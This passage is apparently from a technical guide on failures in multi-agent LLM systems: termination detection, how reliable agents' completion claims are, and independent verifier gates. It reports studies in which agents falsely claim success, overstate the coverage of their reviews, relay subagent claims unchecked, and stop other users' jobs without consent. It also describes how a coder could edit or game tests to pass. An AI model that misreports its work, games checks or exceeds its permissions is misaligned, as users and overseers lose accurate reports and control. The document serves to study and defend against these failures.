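These figures all come from older models, chiefly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with some traces from GPT-4 and smaller open models. Agents in 2026 handle much longer tasks, and the mix of failures may well have shifted. Later researchers have used the categories without repeating the count. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), working with IBM, applied them to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies them to teams that change their own structure and run on two fairly small open models. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) treats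 MAST as a strong point of comparison but derives a separate list of failures for each system from that system's traces.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026), a larger study, classifies 3,211 failed runs using a different list of failure types. A random sample of 50 traces contained all of its broad categories but only about 81% of its 26 specific types. Finding nearly all of the specific types took 2,000 traces. A team that reviews 50 of its own failed runs can therefore expect to find its main kinds of failure but miss some of the rare ones.

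### Tests that a program can run on a trace

A developer with thousands of traces needs a precise test for each failure. *Diagnosing with Insights*, a September 2026 study, distinguishes premature termination from termination miss and defines each as a condition on the recorded steps. A program arranges the trace as a graph, then asks a language model a narrow question about the relevant steps.

The program reports a termination miss if the assistant reasons or calls a tool in any step after one that contains the final answer. It detects premature termination by taking the end conditions from the first instruction that states them and checking whether the last output satisfies them. It also compares each group of *k* consecutive steps with the next *k* steps and reports a loop if the second group repeats the first with no observable progress.

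In the refund run with nobody in charge, after turn 54 the coder repeats its claim in odd-numbered turns and the tester repeats its objection in even-numbered ones. Turns 57 and 58 repeat turns 55 and 56, so with *k* = 2 the loop test can report the livelock at turn 58. The termination-miss test depends on which message counts as the final answer. If the coder's claim at turn 54 counts, every later message is a violation, including the tester's correct objection. The designer therefore has to decide who may give the final answer before using this test.

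The test for premature termination has a different weakness: it compares the last output with the requirements, and that output may be false. If the coder ended the run by falsely stating that all 12 tests had passed, the output could satisfy the requirements while the service still failed three of the tests. Catching this requires evidence from outside the message.

The program is also often wrong. The researchers planted ten kinds of failure in runs that had originally succeeded, producing 303 traces with known faults. The program identified the right kind of failure in 42–46% of them, where an answer counted as correct if any of its suggestions was right. A language model that read the whole trace with the same list of failures was right in only 18–21%. A program like this can help a developer sort through old logs, but a designer should hesitate to let it end a live run on its own.

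### Several users and no one in charge

Cursor's agents shared one project, but agents that serve different people may work toward different results. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied such teams in 77 scenarios with five models. It compared a peer-to-peer team, in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages, with a single coordinator agent that served everyone. It also tested a silent team, whose agents could not exchange messages, and, where it made sense, one agent serving one user without competition. Most combinations of scenario and arrangement had 20 trials.

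In one environment, four to 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget that was too small for all their jobs. Tokens are the units of text by which providers charge for model use. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. The agents had to decide which jobs to run, but none had the authority to decide for the group. The other environments were a queue of code changes waiting for a release, a fully booked clinic with urgent patients, and group orders or bookings made through personal assistants.

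The coordinator did better on average in all four. For Anthropic's two models, the results in three of them were:

| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, peer team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, peer team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic (urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked) | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

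With the personal assistants, the coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the peer teams did. Silent teams reached only 7% and 2% in the token environment. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes, silent teams often did no worse than teams that exchanged messages, and Opus 5's silent teams did better.

As the teams grew, a smaller share of their members acted. In the token environment, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. Larger teams also spent more on jobs they never finished. Like Cursor's flat team, they had no member responsible for the overall result.

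No agent could settle which jobs the group should run, but the job-management tool let any agent stop or shrink another user's job. GPT and Qwen agents did this without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per trial on average, Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never. Trials with such interference usually scored higher than other trials of the same scenario, so judging by the group's total output would make it look beneficial, even though the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk might object.

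The comparison between companies' models calls for some caution. The researchers used Sonnet 5 to judge whether the agents had consent, and didn't check its judgements against people's. The research came from an Anthropic fellowship programme, and one of the three researchers works for Anthropic.

Adding a leader helped in some cases. In the token environment, Paliskara and colleagues gave the Claude teams an extra agent with no jobs of its own, and teams with any version of this leader beat the leaderless team at every size. Even a leader that could only give advice helped, so the leader didn't need exclusive control of the tools. In the release queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they knew the order of priority.

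The personal assistants are a counterexample, because letting only a lead agent complete the order made little difference. When the researchers reran failed trials with this rule, Opus 5 honoured the request in 47.4% of them, against 45.5% in reruns with no change. The lead might not have read the relevant message. In the original trials, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the request was in its context when it ordered in only 47–67% of cases. When the software instead blocked the order until the agent had read its pending messages, 73.1% of reruns honoured the request. Sonnet 5's results were similar, at 29.4% with a lead, 30.3% with no change and 62.3% with the block.

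In the clinic, too, the agents often had the information and didn't act on it. When Opus 5's team failed to book a patient with scattered information in time, at least one agent had every fact about the urgency by the end in 80% of cases. Clearer instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. Naming a decision-maker is one remedy among several, and it works only if that agent knows what to decide and has the facts when deciding.

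### Proving that everyone has stopped

Distributed computing, in which programs on separate machines cooperate by sending messages, has had a solution to part of this problem for decades. Engineers needed to know when a joint computation was over. Each program, or process, is either active or idle, and an idle process becomes active only when it receives a message. The computation has therefore terminated when every process is idle and no message is still on its way.

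Asking each process in turn whether it is idle doesn't establish that they all are. Suppose a controller asks A, which is idle. B then sends A some work and goes idle itself. When the controller asks B, both processes have truthfully reported being idle, but A is now busy.

Dijkstra and Scholten published a solution in *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations* (1980). It requires an acknowledgement for every message and builds a tree as the work spreads. When a message wakes an idle process, the sender becomes that process's parent. The process acknowledges any further messages at once, but it acknowledges the one that woke it only when it is idle and has received acknowledgements for everything it sent. It then leaves the tree. When the root process is idle and has all its acknowledgements, the computation is over.

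Suppose the orchestrator in the refund team gives work to coder A and the tester, and A passes part of its work to coder B. The orchestrator is waiting for two acknowledgements and A for one. The tester sends B a question while B is working, and B acknowledges it immediately because A is already its parent. The tester finishes and acknowledges the orchestrator, which is now waiting only for A. A finishes its own coding but can't acknowledge the orchestrator until B acknowledges A. When B finishes, it acknowledges A, and A acknowledges the orchestrator, which can then determine that all three have stopped.

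Cursor's planners and workers also form a tree, and each worker reports to the planner that requested its task. But the root planner has no information about whether any agent has picked up its tasks, so it can't keep such a tally. The software around the agents could keep it instead, which would probably be better given how badly Cursor's agents handled a simple lock.

Huang's method, from *Detecting Termination of Distributed Processes by External Agents* (1989), uses numerical weights instead of the tree. A controller starts with a weight of 1. Whenever a participant sends work, it attaches part of its weight to the message, and the recipient adds that part to its own. A participant that becomes idle returns all its weight to the controller.

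| Event | Controller | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The controller gives work to A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A gives part of the work to B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A becomes idle and returns its weight | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B becomes idle and returns its weight | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After A returns its quarter, the controller holds 3/4 and can't declare termination, because B still holds the other 1/4. If B then sends A a question with half of B's weight attached, A becomes active again with 1/8, B keeps 1/8, and the controller still holds 3/4. The late message that made the round of questions fail can't mislead the controller here.

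Participants only divide weight or pass it on, so the total is always 1. Every active participant and every message in transit carries some positive weight. If the controller has the full weight of 1, then every participant is idle and no messages are in transit.

The weights must be exact. In a chain of 54 agents, each of which keeps half of the weight it receives and passes on the other half, the last agent holds 2<sup>−54</sup>. Once the other 53 have returned their shares, the controller's total rounds up to 1 in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, and the controller announces termination while one agent is still working. Storing each weight as a ratio of two integers avoids this.

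A crash causes the opposite error. If B fails without returning its quarter, the controller waits at 3/4 forever, so the system also needs a time limit or a way to detect lost agents. A livelocked team keeps its weight in circulation while its agents exchange messages. The method correctly reports that they haven't stopped, but the system needs a separate check to detect that they are making no progress.

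Neither algorithm checks the work itself. Suppose the coder is waiting for the tester to confirm that the test environment is faulty, and the tester is waiting for the coder to repair the code. If waiting counts as idle, both return their weight and the controller correctly concludes that nobody is active. The service passes only nine of its 12 tests, but the controller's total would be 1 even if the service passed all of them.

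## How far to trust an agent that says it has finished

In 13 of the 17 frameworks that Wang and colleagues surveyed, the usual sign of completion is a signal from the model. This can be unreliable because an agent may claim completion when the work is unfinished, or finish the work and never report it.

### Claims compared with the actual outcome

To count false successes, a researcher needs a record of the outcome that doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, took such records from two public benchmarks. In one of them, tau2-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and a program compares the final state of the environment with the state the task required. In a typical false success, an airline agent tells a customer it has refunded $686, but the database has no record of a refund.

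Eight families of recent models produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for set phrases. "Successfully" and "all set", for example, marked a false success, while "I cannot" and "transferred to a human" marked an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. The search found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Human labels matched the automatic ones for 91.5% of the 200 failures that were also labeled by hand.

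| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, as a share of failures | Estimated share of completion claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 7% |

Advani reports the share of failures that agents hide. Someone who has just received a completion claim needs to know how often such claims are false, and the last column estimates this from Advani's counts. The estimate assumes that every successful run ended with a completion claim and that no ambiguous message was one. If all the ambiguous messages were false claims, the overall figure would be 11% instead of 7%.

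Agents in the telecom domain rarely claimed a success they hadn't achieved, perhaps because customers there could check the state of the service themselves. Advani offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, because it rests on one domain with 15 false successes.

The other benchmark, AppWorld, has agents do errands in simulated apps for things like email, shopping and payments. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" in a status field, and tests of the apps' data determine whether the errand was done. The labels come from this field and these tests, so they don't depend on a list of phrases. Of 1,879 failed runs with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success".

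That percentage covers only the two agent designs that sometimes write "fail". Advani excluded the other two because they write "success" whenever they finish, which would have raised the percentage. It also leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing any status. Those agents made no false claim, so counting their runs as failures would lower the percentage. The four models, which include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are old.

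The share of failures in which the agent falsely claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking on tau2-bench, and from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder on AppWorld. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but when it falsely claimed success, it tended to reason that its action should have worked without checking whether it had. On AppWorld, the share was higher for the easiest tasks (88.2%) than for the hardest (70.1%), so claims of success need checking even on simple tasks.

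### Reviews that skipped some of the files

An agent can also misreport what it did, whether or not the result is right. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job's files fit in the model's context, nothing was broken or missing, and the instructions asked the agent to describe the scope of its review. The proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, as they would for a paying user.

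The researchers then searched the record of each run for lines that occur in only one file. They counted a file as touched if even one such line appeared in the agent's context. Even by this generous measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The researchers gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the list of untouched files and had it classify each incomplete review's final report as claiming full coverage, not mentioning the gap or admitting it.

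| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete: claimed full coverage | Incomplete: didn't mention the gap | Incomplete: admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

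Of the reports on incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because they contained false claims or omitted the gaps. Grok rarely made an explicit false claim, but it usually let the reader assume that the review was complete. Across all models, at most 37% of the reports that disclosed no gaps came from reviews that had touched every file.

Each job also contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but they had told readers that their coverage was incomplete.

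These rates come from five jobs that the researchers made demanding because smaller collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against Anthropic's models. A team that reviews three short files should expect much lower rates.

In a team, the orchestrator often writes its report from what the workers told it, so Smyth and colleagues tested delegation separately. In 1,200 further runs, they either required six models to use subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) or forbade it. Delegation led to more complete reviews. But when a delegated review still missed files, 83–100% of the final reports, depending on the model, didn't disclose it. Among incomplete reviews, the Claude models wrote misleading reports more often with subagents than without, while the GPT models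 did so close to 100% of the time either way.

Anthropic also acknowledges this problem in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, writing that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (quoted by Smyth and colleagues). In the card's summary, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of, but also calls it the company's most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. A good score on such a broad audit evidently doesn't show whether a model's completion reports are accurate.

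Errors accumulate when an orchestrator reports success because each of its workers claimed it. Suppose each worker's claim is right 93% of the time, as in the estimate from tau2-bench, and their errors are independent. With three workers, all the claims are true only about 80% of the time, and with ten workers this falls to 48%.

### Real work, wrong conclusion

Benchmarks can't show how often agents falsely report success in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. They compared each report with the record of the work before it and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Such a claim may be trivial, like a wrong count of files, so the percentage is not a rate of false success.

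The researchers collected 339 claims that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated the agent's success. The sample over-represents errors that users notice, and users are more likely to notice a broken feature than a mistaken explanation.

The agents had seldom made up the work they reported. In one session the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request that the user wanted updated still showed conflicts. In another the agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the service was healthy because it was still running the old version. In a third, a plugin passed a test with a simulated client but hung when the user started it for real. A supervisor who asked only whether the tests had passed would have accepted all three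 reports.

After the user objected, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases account for much of the average time.

### Why language-model judges miss false success

A designer who doubts the agents' reports may ask another language model to read the log and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five judge models with five ways of asking, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64. It scored 0.63 when given the full specification of the task, which the agent hadn't seen.

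Advani's comparison of false successes with honest failures helps to explain the poor scores. Every judge found the honest failures more suspicious, whichever way Advani asked, even though both kinds of run had failed and a judge that looked only at the outcome should have found them about equally suspicious. For the three judges that Advani examined further, confident wording shifted the score by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that wrote "your refund has been processed" therefore got a better score than one that admitted it couldn't process the refund.

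Confident language can't be the whole explanation, though. Sonnet's score rose from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the closing message. But when Advani removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the user's requests and the tools' output, no judge scored above 0.61. The judges also had trouble working out the environment's state from the tool results.

Much simpler programs did better. They count words and pairs of words in the log, give more weight to rare ones, and learn from labelled examples which ones go with false success. On tasks absent from the training examples, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. But the programs learn the vocabulary of one business, so those trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.67 to 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the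 new domain, the score recovered to about 0.8.

Suppose a company has 1,000 runs like those on tau2-bench, of which 70 are false successes, and its staff can review 100. If the program picks the 100 most suspicious, about 50 will be false successes and the rest will be false alarms. The other 20 or so false successes will go unreviewed. The program is accurate enough to help decide which runs people should review first, but not to accept or refuse work by itself. When Advani rewrote honest failure messages in a confident style, the verdicts of both the programs and the judges changed in roughly 20–25% of cases.

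Two of Advani's comparisons overstate the advantage of the simple programs. In one, the programs recover 72% of false successes when they flag a tenth of the runs, against 13% for the best judge. But the published recall and precision imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the programs' test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs would have recovered only about 22% of them. The AUROC scores, which don't depend on that proportion, support a smaller advantage.

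The other is AppWorld, where the program scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. The sample contains no successful runs, so both had to separate failed runs in which the agent claimed success from those in which it didn't. A judge that correctly called every run a failure would have scored 0.5. The program had in effect learned to predict which failed agents would write "success" in the status field, which anyone can see by reading the field.

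The judges in this study are also at least a generation old. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report and the record of the work, and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They then had it compare each claim with the record, guided by their list of common errors. This method, FaithDetector, found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Its macro-F1, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the plain question.

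These figures come from a different task and aren't comparable with an AUROC. The annotators had judged the claims from the same records that FaithDetector received, so both would count a false claim as faithful if it matched the record. Still, the gain from 59.7% to 87.0% came without a change of model. A designer who wants a model to check reports should ask it to compare each claim with the evidence rather than give an overall impression of success.

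### Progress reports along the way

Teams also need accurate progress reports before the work ends, because an orchestrator plans around them. Wang and colleagues added a requirement to the telecom and retail tasks of tau2-bench that the agent end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but the task unfinished, or completed. Before checking the agent's tag, a program determined the correct one by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reading the resulting state. That state is the same in the first two stages, because the agent hasn't acted yet, so either tag counted as correct there.

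Four of the 11 models that ran the full set of telecom tasks hardly ever wrote the tag. Those that did were reliable at some stages and unreliable at others, as four generations of OpenAI's models illustrate:

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
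| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped all its replies in JSON, a data format, and GPT-5.6-sol wrapped about a third. The figures for both models are based on their replies with the wrapper removed. Under the strict reading that Wang and colleagues had planned, Astra scored zero throughout, which shows that a program may fail to find a report even when the report is accurate.

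GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 nearly always gave a wrong tag in the middle of the task, usually for a stage they had already passed. Astra made no mid-task errors in 726 checks but reported completion in only 65 of the 135 checks where the task was complete. In the other 70, it named an earlier stage. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake less often, with 64% correct after completion.

An orchestrator that relied on Astra's tags would rarely accept unfinished work, but about half the time it would keep a finished run going, causing the kind of lag that Cim and colleagues measured. This may be because the model used "completed" to mean that the customer's issue was resolved. Of its 70 errors, 18 came after it had transferred the customer to a person, as the task required, and 42 came before the customer had confirmed in writing that the problem was gone. Defining "completed" as reaching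 the state the task requires might remove some of these errors.

Researchers can't choose where the checks fall in real dialogues, so Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support, with the earlier turns fixed and the correct report determined in advance. Each script stopped at five points. A report was due at four of them, and at the fifth the agent was supposed to call a tool without reporting. For six of the seven models in the main comparison, accuracy was 29 to 89 percentage points higher at the end of the task than before it. Most errors were missing reports or tool calls where a report was due, and telling the model the true stage helped little, so the models were mostly failing to report rather than misjudging the stage. Claude Opus 5, tested in a later group, was right 98.8% of the time once these scripted tasks were finished, so its weakness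 after completion on tau2-bench doesn't carry over to every setting.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments with household agents, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 often ended a task with a false report, while InternVL3.5-38B and one version of Qwen3-VL-32B more often used up their steps without reporting at all. Judging the outcome from camera images was hard even in simple cases. When the only job was to look at an object and report its state, such as on or off, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 90.4% of episodes, GPT-5.4 in 72.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45.6%.

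Chen and colleagues then gave the agents feedback on whether their actions had worked. The agents achieved the required state more often, but their final reports improved only in models whose reports already tracked that state. Better tools may therefore help agents finish more work without making their reports more reliable.

### When someone else will do the rest

In a team, an agent often completes one step and leaves the next to another agent with different tools. Wang and colleagues' scripted tasks include a similar case, in which the request is to move a meeting and then notify the participants, and the agent has just moved the meeting. The task is unfinished no matter who is supposed to send the notices, so the correct report is "something changed but the task unfinished".

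In the ordinary version, the agent had the tool for the second step. In the altered version, the researchers removed that tool and added a field to the agent's context stating that another system would handle the pending step. Across nine models, the share of responses that falsely reported completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The increases for individual models ranged from 9 to 88 percentage points.

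In this comparison, no agent lost only the tool or only the responsibility, so the 58-point rise can't be divided between the two changes. Part of the rise comes from agents reporting more often. They reported in 75.8% of responses with the changes, up from 30.7% without them.

A follow-up with eight models varied the two factors separately and added a third, whether the latest feedback suggested that the problem was resolved. Withdrawing the tool increased false completion for all eight models and under every wording, and assigning the step to another system increased it too. The extra reports produced by withdrawing the tool included correct ones as well as false ones. These effects are averages over the other two factors and come from a slightly different set of models, so it is still unclear how much each change contributed to the original 58 points.

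By "completed", the agents may have meant "nothing remains for me to do", which was true, rather than holding a false belief about the task. Whatever they meant, an orchestrator that reads it as "the customer's request is complete" will make the same mistake. Teams could have agents report the state of their own part and of the whole task in separate fields. This precaution follows from one reading of the result, and the experiment doesn't test it.

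In the refund team, the orchestrator might give a coder the repair but no means of running the tests, and tell it that the tester will run them. If the rates from the experiment carried over, the coder would mark 64 of 100 such half-finished hand-overs "completed", compared with six if it could run the tests and was responsible for doing so. Having the tester run the 12 tests after each of the 100 hand-overs would cost $25 at $0.25 a turn, while releasing one faulty version would cost $200 a week. The rates may well differ in a real team, since they come from 12 scripted storylines with one agent in each.

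Asking the agent again is a poor substitute for the tests. Wang and colleagues directly asked models that had wrongly reported completion what stage they were at, and all 820 answers repeated the error. After the earlier report was deleted from the conversation, no model was right more than 0.6% of the time. When models had only left out their report, 98% of 2,654 answers to a direct question named the right stage. But the right stage was "gathering information" in all of those cases, so the result is weak evidence of how models would answer at the end of a task.

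How the program responds to a report can matter as much as the report's accuracy. In the comparison where the marker set-up completed 40.8% of tasks and the no-tool-call set-up 53.8%, the program ended a marker session as soon as a marker was missing, though it could have asked the agent for one. In MAST's terms, this is premature termination. The 13.0-point gap could come from this strictness, the extra reporting instructions, or both. The gap also varied by model, with seven doing better without markers, by 4 to 68 points, and one doing 25 points worse.

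Wang and colleagues also tried a controller that ignored the agents' reports and worked out the stage from the environment. It completed 40.8% of tasks, no better than the markers, when its prompt to continue didn't authorise the agent to use default values, and 81.1% when it did. Both versions worked out the stage in the same way, so a designer who replaces agents' claims with recorded state still has to give the agents what they need to continue.

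### What a completion claim is still useful for

A team can use an agent's claim that it has finished to decide when to check the work. If the refund team ran its 12 tests after each of the 54 turns, the 54 extra turns would double the bill from $13.50 to $27.00. Running them only when a coder claims completion might take two test runs, which would cost $0.50 in total. This saving depends on the coder reporting its success, which Astra often failed to do in the telecom tasks. An additional test run every ten turns would cost $1.25 over the 54 turns and would find finished work within about ten turns, even if the coder didn't report it.

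An agent's claim that it has finished is enough on its own when a test would cost more than the expected loss from accepting the claim untested. Suppose 7% of the coder's claims are false, as in the estimate from tau2-bench. If a false claim leads to a week of double payments costing $200, the expected loss is $14.00, so a $0.25 test is worthwhile. For the throwaway draft, where a wrong acceptance costs $2, the expected loss is $0.14 and the test costs more than it saves. The team needs its own error rate for this calculation, because the tau2-bench estimate was 12% for retail and 0.4% for telecom.

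An admission that work is incomplete deserves more weight than a claim that it is complete. The agents that admitted to skipping files had missed three-quarters of the planted defects, so their warnings were worth acting on. Believing an admission usually adds a few turns, whereas a false claim of completion may put a faulty service into use if the team believes it. Teams should avoid discouraging admissions. A judge that marks down honestly reported failures, as Advani's did, would discourage them if a developer used its scores to choose which agents or instructions to keep.

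Finally, a detailed claim gives a verifier something specific to check. An agent that reports only "the refund service is fixed" leaves the verifier to work out what to look for. A better report would name the version of the code, the 12 tests, the command that ran them and where their output is stored. The verifier can then confirm that the tests ran on that version and that the same version is in use. These checks would have exposed the "deployed and healthy" report. Liu's stopping rule requires this kind of evidence before work is accepted.

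## Giving a verifier the power to accept or refuse the work

A false completion claim does little harm if a verifier checks it before anyone relies on it. A verifier compares the work with stated criteria and may be a program, a language model or a person. A gate is a point that a completion claim can't pass unless the verifier accepts it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes a gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the next step. If the refund team's tester reports three failures and the service goes into use anyway, the tester is only an adviser. In Jarmak's scheme, a worker's own report can advance its attempt only as far as "outcome ready", and completing the work requires independently observed evidence.

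### Five steps, applied to the refund service

A team can set up a gate as follows:

1. Write the criteria before the work starts.
2. Keep the criteria and the checking code where the worker can't change them.
3. Have the worker submit evidence with its claim.
4. Check the work itself and not the worker's account of it.
5. On refusal, return reasons that the worker can act on.

The owner of the refund service has 12 acceptance tests, so most of the criteria exist before the first turn. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes a fuller document, the Verification Contract, which a person approves before anyone writes code. For each requirement, it lists guarantees that a test could prove false and the evidence that each guarantee needs. One of the paper's examples, which suits the refund service, is that retrying a payment must never create a second transaction. The contract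 also records questions that the specification leaves open. For example, if a customer asks twice for $40, the second request may be a duplicate or may concern a second purchase. Without an agreed answer, a coder will pick one interpretation and probably not mention it.

A list of criteria can omit something important, especially what the work must leave unchanged. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of postponing a briefing by a day, which should change the calendar entry and the team announcement but not a settled flight booking. The paper's system operates ordinary applications through the screen. It treats a task as complete only if a fresh look at the screen confirms that the requested values are in place and the protected ones haven't changed. It also requires evidence that the agent made the change, so an agent can't take credit for something that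 was already true. One of the 12 refund tests should therefore compare last month's refund records before and after the repair.

The coders need to know the requirements, but they don't need permission to edit the tests. A coder who could edit them could delete the three failing tests or change the settings so that the test program skips them. Whether the coders may read the tests is a separate choice. A coder who sees that a test sends order 1001 twice could write code that refuses a second refund only for order 1001. Sion and April therefore withhold the verifier's tests from the builder. But coders can't run hidden tests themselves and may need more attempts, so the owner might show them eight of the tests and hide four.

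At turn 54 the coder submits its claim with its evidence, including the version of the code that the claim covers. The verifier fetches that version and runs all 12 tests itself. It doesn't need the coder's explanation that the test environment is at fault. A language-model verifier is better off not seeing that explanation, because confident messages raised the scores that Advani's judges gave to failed runs.

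Only nine of the 12 tests pass, so the verifier refuses the claim. For the double payment, it reports that two requests with the same number produced two payments of $40, and that the rule allows one payment per request. Sion and April return the same three things: the input, the observed behaviour and the guarantee it violates. Their verifier doesn't propose a repair, because it would then become a second builder with the builder's incentives. The coders repair the faults and submit a new version, which needs a new verdict because the first doesn't cover later edits. This time all 12 tests pass, and the verifier accepts the claim.

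### What makes a verifier independent

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj and colleagues define the two parties precisely. A worker is any procedure that takes a specification and a workspace (a set of files), may change the files, and returns a transcript. It may state in the transcript that it has finished, but no other part of the system reads that statement. They use the word "gate" for the checking procedure itself, which reads the workspace and returns a verdict without changing the files or reading the transcript. The worker and the gate are independent if:

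- they are distinct objects;
- the gate's input excludes the worker's transcript; and
- the gate's code is in a part of the workspace that the worker can't write to.

Before the run, the system's author lists the protected files, including the gate's code, its reference data and the settings that determine which tests run. Many teams keep a validation step in the same code repository as the work. This arrangement meets only the first condition. A single change can alter both the service and its test, and the validation step often receives the worker's own description as input.

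The gate's verdict can be pass, reject or incapacity. It may report incapacity only if someone called it incorrectly or a protected file is missing or unreadable. If the coder submits an empty file or code that won't load, the verdict is "reject", because producing a working file was the coder's job. If the 12 tests are missing, the verdict is "incapacity" and the run ends in an error. The owner can then tell whether to send the coders back to work or repair the verifier.

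Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that their conditions don't prevent the worker and the gate from making the same mistake. If one model misreads the specification and writes both the service and the tests, the two can agree and both be wrong, wherever the files are stored. Sion and April ask for more. They adapt three kinds of independence from a standard for checking critical software:

| Kind | What it requires | How the refund team could lose it |
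|---|---|---|
| Technical | The verifier doesn't share the worker's conversation, reasoning or products, and may use a different model | The tester starts from the coder's summary of the repair |
| Managerial | The worker's orchestration doesn't start, configure or stop the verifier | The orchestrator skips the tester because few turns remain |
| Incentive | The verifier's objective doesn't depend on the worker's success | The owner keeps the tester instructions that produce the most "finished" runs |

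The refund team's tester lacks managerial independence from the start because the orchestrator assigns its work. A program outside the run would fix this by starting the tests whenever a claim arrives.

Sion and April's experiment covers only technical independence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, and wrote its own tests for them. A second instance of the same model, which had not seen the builder's conversation, acted as verifier. It wrote tests from the specification alone and added more after reading the code. Sion and April ran both sets of tests on 46 versions of the services, each with one planted fault, and repeated the whole process five times. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults, and the verifier's caught 95.4%.

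The difference came from behaviour that the builder had implemented correctly but never tested. In two of the planted faults, a protection was tied to the login session when it should have been tied to the user. One of these protections was the key that prevents a repeated payment. The builder's tests never caught either fault, while the verifier's caught them in six of ten chances. On the equipment-loans service, both sets of tests caught the same 14 of 15 faults every time.

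GPT-5.5 caught only 85.1% when it replaced Claude as the verifier. Using another company's model added nothing here, even though such a model might be expected to miss different errors. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may just write weaker tests. Still, a designer who can adopt only one measure has better evidence for giving the verifier a separate context than for using a separate model.

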